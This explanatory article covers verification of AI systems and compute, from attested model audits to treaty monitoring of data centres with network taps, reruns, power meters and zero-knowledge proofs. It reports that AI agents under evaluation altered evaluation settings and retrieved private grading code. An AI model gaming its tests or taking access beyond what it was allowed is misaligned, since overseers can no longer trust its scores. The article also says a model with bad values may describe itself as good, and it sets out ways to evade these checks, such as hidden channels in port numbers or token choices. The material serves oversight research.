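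Asking a model about its values has the same weakness as asking a computer whether it has been compromised. Developers train models to describe themselves in approved ways, so a model with bad values may well give the same reply as a model with good ones, which makes the reply very weak evidence. An attestation report can prove that a particular model gave the reply, but it doesn't make the reply any more likely to be true.

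### Keeping the test out of the model's reach

A score also cannot be trusted if the model being tested can change how the score is calculated. According to OpenAI, AI agents under evaluation in July 2026 changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code from the company's computers.

In Attestable Audits, the signed statement includes a hash of the test program and questions, so a verifier would notice if an agent had altered them before the machine measured them. The hash stays the same if an agent only reads the answers, or if it changes the grading program in memory after the measurement. The prototype ran the model and the test program in the same sandbox, which is reasonable for a model that only answers questions. An agent that can run commands should be on a different machine from the grading program and the answers, with no access to the grader except to submit its work.

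Records of an agent's actions need the same separation. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains that a log can be complete and correctly signed even if somebody has replaced the model or turned off its safety filter, because the signature shows only that the software holding the key produced the log. Evidence identifying that software has to come from hardware that the operator can't rewrite. If the agent might tamper with the log, the signing key also has to be out of the agent's reach.

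### What a fixed result is good for

Attested tests are useful even though a dangerous model can pass them, because they establish which configuration a result refers to. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that a claim about an attested configuration remains tied to that configuration as long as the attestation infrastructure is intact.

This makes mistakes easier to trace. Suppose a model that passed its audit gives a user dangerous medical advice. Under the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the user has a signed statement linking the advice to the model and its score, and can take it to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. The developer can't claim that the advice came from a different version. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car accident, after which the operator could show in court that the model driving the car had passed its audit. Their system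 would also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

Others can also reuse the result. If ten hospitals run the model with the same hash, they can all rely on one audit, provided they use the settings the auditor tested. When someone discovers a fault, all ten can tell at once that they are affected. The developer will probably fix it by fine-tuning the model, which changes the hash, so the old score will no longer apply. A PAL\*M statement could then show which model the new one came from and what data the developer added, which would help an auditor decide which tests to repeat first.

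## Checking AI computation without trusting the operator's chips

The attested tests in the previous section need a chip maker or cloud provider that every party accepts. Suppose two rival states agree to limit the size of the AI models they train, and to run only models that have passed certain safety tests. Each wants evidence that the other is keeping the agreement. Neither accepts attestation keys from the other's chip makers, and either side could put pressure on a manufacturer in a third country. Rival companies may face a milder version of this problem.

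In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya writes that states are unlikely to trust chip companies to resist foreign governments, let alone the companies' own. Inspecting the chips can miss sabotage. Researchers have sabotaged a circuit by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which adds no parts and is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. TEE.fail showed that an operator can also extract attestation keys from its own processors.

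Recent proposals therefore treat the AI chips as untrusted and collect evidence outside them, from network cables, power supplies and separate computers. These devices need protection too, so guards and inspectors become part of the trusted computing base.

The proposals assume that a cheating state wants to stay hidden. If q is the chance of detection, C the cost of being caught and G the expected gain from cheating, the agreement deters cheating when

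q × C > G.

A secret cheater loses if it fails once, so the system doesn't have to make cheating impossible. This makes the verifier's task easier than ordinary computer security, where an openly hostile intruder can keep trying after many failures.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to collect evidence, which they call layers:

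| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the chips' work | The verifier may not trust the chips' suppliers |
| Network taps | Data passing between machines | The most thorough taps need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals | The readings are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
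| Interviews | Staff who give themselves away | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues drew on 18 interviews with experts and considered only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They believe a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. The layers also fail for different reasons, since a flaw in a chip wouldn't stop a whistleblower from coming forward. But they expect that operators could get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until engineers make substantial progress on them.

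The first layer provides the best information about what a chip is doing, but it is the hardest to repair. If the security features of existing AI chips prove inadequate, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By contrast, taps and sensors can be added to existing data centres.

### Following one job through an audit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require operators to declare what their chips are doing, admit inspectors and let a treaty body rerun some of the declared work. The MIRI draft sets out how this might work in detail. Suppose a user sends a question to an AI model in a monitored data centre:

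1. The question enters a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips through a monitored cable, the group's only connection to the outside.
2. A network tap, a device that copies passing data, hashes the question and the answer along with all the other traffic. It sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. The operator stores the traffic and keeps a list of which hashes belong to which job.
4. Weeks later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random and sends them to a sealed auditing room inside the operator's own data centre.
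5. The operator supplies the stored data. Computers in the room confirm that it gives the chosen hashes.
6. They rerun the job and compare the result with the recorded answer.
7. They check whether the agreement allowed the job, for instance whether the model was on the approved list.
8. If everything is in order, only a confirmation leaves the room.

The hashes prevent the operator from inventing a harmless record after learning which jobs the verifier has chosen. The verifier can also recheck old records with better analysis software, so a cheater has to produce records that will also pass checks developed later.

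The auditing room contains at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They receive the same data, and their outputs must match before any result leaves the room. Nuclear inspectors have used a simpler version of this idea in a system called CIVET, which analyses radiation from a warhead and shows the inspector only a yes or no.

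Rerunning an AI model takes fast chips, which are too complicated for anyone to trust. Cankaya proposes controlling each chip with a small, simple computer, which sends it the question but withholds the operator's answer. A sabotaged chip then can't copy that answer, so it has to do the calculation.

### A tap without a trusted processor

Taps are ordinary commercial products. The Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices from one manufacturer to record and timestamp its traffic. But if the verifier and the operator are rivals, the verifier could use a tap it built to steal the operator's secrets, and the operator could build one that produces false hashes.

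*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML) describes a design that avoids this dilemma. The design relies on optical splitters, in which fused glass fibres divide a beam of light into two identical signals. A splitter has no software or logic, so both sides can inspect it.

The verifier's processor hashes the data centre's traffic and sends the hashes over a fibre. A splitter gives the operator a copy of this signal. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own record of the traffic and can see at once if the processor has sent anything else. The processor might still hide information in the timing of its signals, so the operator's equipment relays the hashes at fixed intervals. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that this equipment hasn't altered them.

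The operator can hide messages too. Every internet connection uses a port number, and the choice between 5000 and 5001 can carry one bit. At 1,000 connections a second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway overwrites such numbers with random ones, but whoever picked the random numbers could use them to send messages. The two sides therefore pick them together. Each commits to a secret number, a for the operator and b for the verifier, and they reveal the numbers only when both have committed. The gateway uses

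r = a XOR b,

which compares the two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. Neither side can steer r, because neither can change its own number after seeing the other's.

Hashes can also leak the tokens they cover. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and look up each hash it received. The researchers calculate that a specialised chip could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month, so each hash should cover at least ten.

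Storing the traffic is affordable. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs might produce 200 million tokens a second. At 200 bytes per token, that comes to 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives to hold it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

The gateway doesn't exist yet. The researchers ran a simulation in Python that handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other teams have built devices that clean up traffic at that speed, but only for a single owner who trusts the device.

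### How many jobs to check

Suppose the operator declares N jobs, k of them falsely, and the verifier checks n at random. If a check always exposes a false declaration, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ.

| Jobs checked | 1% false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | 9.5% |
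| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% | 25.9% |

For a 95 per cent chance of detecting cheating, the number of randomly chosen jobs an auditor must check is about 3 divided by the share of jobs that are false. If 0.1 per cent are false, that means checking about 3,000 jobs, and the chance of detection is almost the same whether the operator ran a million jobs or a billion. Auditing a huge data centre could therefore take relatively little computation.

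Sampling works much less well when a few jobs can do harm. If 10 jobs in a million are false, 3,000 checks have only a 3 per cent chance of finding one, and the verifier would have to check about a quarter of all the jobs for a 95 per cent chance. Sampling is therefore better for detecting violations that need a lot of computation, such as training a large model, than for detecting a single forbidden question.

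Reruns may also miss some false declarations. If a rerun exposes each one with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − dk/N)ⁿ. Halving d means checking about twice as many jobs for the same protection. If reruns can never detect a certain trick, d is zero for that trick and a larger sample doesn't help.

### Why honest computers disagree

A rerun on different hardware often gives a slightly different result, even if everyone is honest. Computers round numbers, and rounding makes the order of addition matter. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding from left to right,

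(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100,

because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times. But

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101,

because 100.8 rounds up. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and its order depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests it handles at once.

The differences are usually tiny. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of programs that turn text into lists of numbers, found that changing the batch size altered the results by about 0.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.0001 in 16-bit arithmetic on a GPU. With one 8-bit method, the other inputs in the batch could change a result by up to 0.03. Repeating the 32-bit calculation under the same conditions gave identical results.

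In a language model, a tiny numerical difference can decide which of two almost equally likely tokens comes next, and the rest of the answer may then change too. In one experiment, a large model answered the same question 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and gave 80 different answers. A verifier that only compared texts would therefore wrongly flag many honest operators.

### Setting a tolerance

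*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares answers one token at a time. The verifier runs its own copy of the model on the question and the operator's whole answer, and checks which token the model would have produced at each position. An early difference therefore can't make everything after it differ too. Processing a finished answer is also faster than generating one, often by a factor of three to five.

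The operator and verifier also agree on a seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. For each possible token i, the verifier adds the model's score ℓᵢ to a random number gᵢ from the seed:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ.

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness affects the choice. The token with the highest z should win. If the operator reported a different token, t, the verifier calculates

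δ = (highest z) − zₜ.

Suppose the verifier's best token has a z of 9.42. If the operator's token has a z of 9.40, δ is 0.02, and rounding is a likely explanation. If its z is 6.30, δ is 3.12, which is much harder to explain by rounding. In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, so δ was usually zero.

The verifier averages δ over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. It chooses the threshold by running the approved model on trusted machines, including every type of hardware the operator is allowed to use, and recording how far honest results differ. With this method, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish the approved model almost perfectly from a copy with weights rounded to 4 bits.

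Allowing more types of hardware widens the range of results that count as honest, so smaller violations can go undetected. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted both A100 and H200 GPUs for one model, they had trouble detecting an increase in the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. They detected it much more easily when both sides used the H200.

A tolerance also leaves room for hidden messages, because an operator can choose either of two tokens whenever they are nearly tied. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the total is

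0.1 × 200,000 × 2,000 = 40 million bits a second,

enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the GPUs are always busy and the operator controls every answer, but it is still by far the largest leak the researchers expect to remain in their design.

### Reproducing every bit

The verifier would not need a tolerance if it knew the exact order of the additions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, June 2026) reported that ordinary AI software gives bit-for-bit identical results if the type of chip, the software, the weights' number format, the batch size and the division of work between chips stay the same. Results also matched across different cards of the same type. The exceptions came from a few routines for models with rounded weights, in which parts of the GPU add to a shared total in whatever order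 they finish.

Of these conditions, only the batch size normally changes while a model is running, so the operator would have to record one extra number for each pass through the model.

The verifier doesn't need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs, and tested it on a complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights. Different chips and software leave different rounding errors, so a mismatch can indicate that the operator didn't use the declared setup. An operator who secretly increased the batch size to fit in undeclared work would usually change the last digits of the declared answers. But some batch sizes give identical results, especially with long questions, so the change would sometimes go undetected.

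The program may be too slow. An expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating AI chips in software costs about 10,000 times as much as using the chips. Cankaya hasn't yet tried to make the program efficient, and even a slow one might be practical if it checked only a small sample. Operators could instead use software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. An early version reduced output by about 20 per cent, but the Chinese company DeepSeek reports very little loss with its own.

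### Power readings and missing computation

Rerunning the operator's declared jobs can't reveal undeclared ones, so the verifier also needs to know whether the declared jobs account for everything the chips did.

Suppose a data centre has 1,000 AI chips that each use 700 watts when busy and 100 when idle, and the declared jobs keep them busy 60 per cent of the time. The expected power use is

1,000 × (0.6 × 700 + 0.4 × 100) = 460,000 watts.

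If the meter shows an average of 520,000 watts, the 60,000 watts above the estimate could come from 100 chips doing undeclared work all the time, since each busy chip adds 600 watts. But if the estimate could be wrong by 5 per cent, or 23,000 watts, the operator could keep about 38 chips busy undetected. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, the same percentage error could hide 3,800.

An operator could also exaggerate how much computation its declared jobs need. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier estimate how fast each job should run and investigate if the declared jobs seem unnecessarily slow. They acknowledge that this method is imprecise. Keeping the errors small might require a sensor for every chip, or millions in total. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less exact.

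Some researchers hope to tell training from ordinary use by the pattern of power consumption. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this is likely to be difficult if a state is trying to disguise its work. They prefer to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other and a slow one to the outside. The slow connection is enough for questions and answers, but not for the huge volumes of data that groups exchange to train a model together.

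Another idea is to fill a machine's memory so that it has no room for hidden work. The verifier loads random data into the memory and then asks for pieces of it at short notice. Reading local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000, so a late answer suggests that the operator has moved the data to free up space. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network.

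### Zero-knowledge proofs of an answer

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for an auditing room. It lets an operator prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data that went into it. Let C be a public description of the calculation, x the question, y the answer and w the secret weights. The operator proves that it knows some w for which

C(x, w) = y.

If the operator has already published a hash of the weights, the proof can also show that the weights used in the calculation match it. The software turns the calculation into a large set of equations and tests them at random points. A false step will almost certainly make the test fail. The verifier learns nothing else about the weights.

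The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. ZKML takes about an hour to prove a single result from a model with 81 million weights. zkLLM, a faster system from 2024, takes 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer at this speed would take 18 days, and conclude that such proofs are impractical.

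That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. Cankaya points out that one pass can cover a whole question and answer of up to 2,048 tokens, because the answer already exists when the audit begins. One GPU can then prove about 108 answers a day. Setting aside 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 would give about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the answers broke the rules. For a model 100 times as large, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much computation, but this extrapolates far beyond the models anyone has tested.

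These systems also calculate with whole numbers, so they prove only a close approximation of the GPU's computation. The verifier would again have to allow for small differences, or else need a proof that includes the GPU's rounding. Nobody has yet produced such a proof for a language model.

### Proving a training run

Training is harder to prove because it repeats a more complicated calculation millions of times. VeriLoRA, a system for fine-tuning, takes about 250 seconds to prove one small step for a model with 13 billion weights. Baker and colleagues report an estimate that proving a whole training run with existing methods would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

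Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a cheaper approach in June 2026. The operator publishes hashes of the training data, the initial weights and the model's design before it starts. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while taps hash the traffic between machines. The auditor later chooses a step at random and some of the numbers calculated in it. The operator repeats the step on its GPUs and proves only that the chosen numbers are correct and match the earlier hashes. With 4,605 numbers, the chance of missing an error that affects 1 per cent of the results is

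0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰.

The researchers estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model like Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Most of the increase would come from making the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order, which the researchers measured on only eight GPUs, with a model of 7 billion weights. The rest of the full-scale cost estimate is a projection. They also list thirteen open problems.

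The riskiest of these is proving backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust the weights, for a model with at least a million weights. The researchers say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. The proposal also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Many leading models depend on at least one of these, so even a successful first version would leave out much of today's training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype is possible in about three years.

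### What people have built so far

| Part | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial taps and a slow simulation of the ICML gateway | A gateway that rivals have built and tried to defeat |
| Reruns with a tolerance | Open-source software by Karvonen and colleagues | A way to prevent hidden messages |
| Exact reruns | An imitation of several Nvidia GPUs | A version fast enough for regular audits |
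| Auditing room | Simpler systems for nuclear warheads | A room that can rerun AI models |
| Power accounting | Ordinary power meters | A reliable way to convert readings into computation |
| Proofs of answers | Proofs for models with up to 13 billion weights | Larger models and the GPU's own arithmetic |
| Proofs of training | Proofs of single fine-tuning steps | A proof for a complete training run |

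The software for checking answers is the most advanced part, and anyone with a copy of a public model can use it today. Nobody has connected all the parts in one data centre and tested them by having a skilled team try to cheat.

### Sites that nobody declared

An operator could obey every rule in its declared data centres and train a forbidden model somewhere else. The designers of the ICML gateway leave this problem out, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes, in discussing checks on chips, that the parties have already located most of the world's AI chips.

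Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips there, record where they go and watch them with cameras. Older chips are harder to find because they left the factory before anyone was counting. Operators may also combine several sites with a few thousand chips each, so inspectors can't safely ignore small sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) leaves open whether people could break an agreement by using consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, which are far more numerous.

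*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares inspections with a less intrusive method, in which a trusted server measures how long a chip takes to reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of the server. But the chip has to sign its reply with a protected key, so the method relies on the hardware root of trust that the other proposals are designed to avoid. Inspectors who visit the site can count the chips themselves.

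### Secrets in the auditing room

The verifier's computers in the auditing room handle the rival's weights and its customers' conversations. Cankaya warns that even a few bits leaked from this room could matter, whereas the monitored data centre can tolerate small leaks. A rigged computer could leak one bit by giving a wrong result, because the systems would then disagree and the expected message wouldn't leave the room. The two sides would have to limit how many such failures they accept.

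Guards could watch the room far more closely than a data centre, because it could be as small as three racks of equipment. Whether a security agency would ever let a rival's computer read its best model is as much a political question as a technical one, and zero-knowledge proofs would avoid that question.

### A fault or a violation?

The sampling formula also applies to false alarms. If an honest job fails its check with probability f, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

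1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For f = 0.1 per cent and n = 3,000, this is 95 per cent, the same as the chance of catching an operator that lies about 0.1 per cent of its jobs. The verifier therefore can't tell from one failed check whether the operator is lying.

The MIRI draft treats this as a serious danger. A mismatch might come from cheating, a mistake in the auditing software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. The agreement won't deter cheaters if they can always blame a malfunction, but it will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning about acting on ambiguous evidence.

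Accidental faults can be large, too. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that kept its models from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. An auditor who recomputed the affected answers would probably have found many mismatches.

Testing the equipment beforehand would help show how often honest machines fail. If they fail 1 check in 10,000, then 3,000 checks should give about 0.3 failures on average, and the chance of five or more is below 1 in 60,000. But this calculation assumes that faults occur independently, and a single software bug can cause hundreds at once. The verifier still has to find the cause of any failures. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown if doubts remain. Missing records are easier to judge, because an operator who can't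 produce data that matches the tap's hash has failed the check, whatever the reason.

### Time to build

Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that most of the methods they studied would need years of research. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that special chips for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install. MIRI's newer design uses parts that companies already sell, with the aim of installing them within weeks or months of an agreement. Engineers first need to finish several components and have attackers test them.

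States could begin with methods that need no new technology. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras, and governments can set up channels for whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart argue that generous physical access can often replace missing technology, if a state is willing to grant it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests testing the technical methods on export controls, where they would be useful even without a treaty.

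Delay also makes the technical task harder, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The 3,800 chips that a 5 per cent error might hide could do more each year. Baker and colleagues therefore expect taps and sensors to be most useful in the early years of an agreement.
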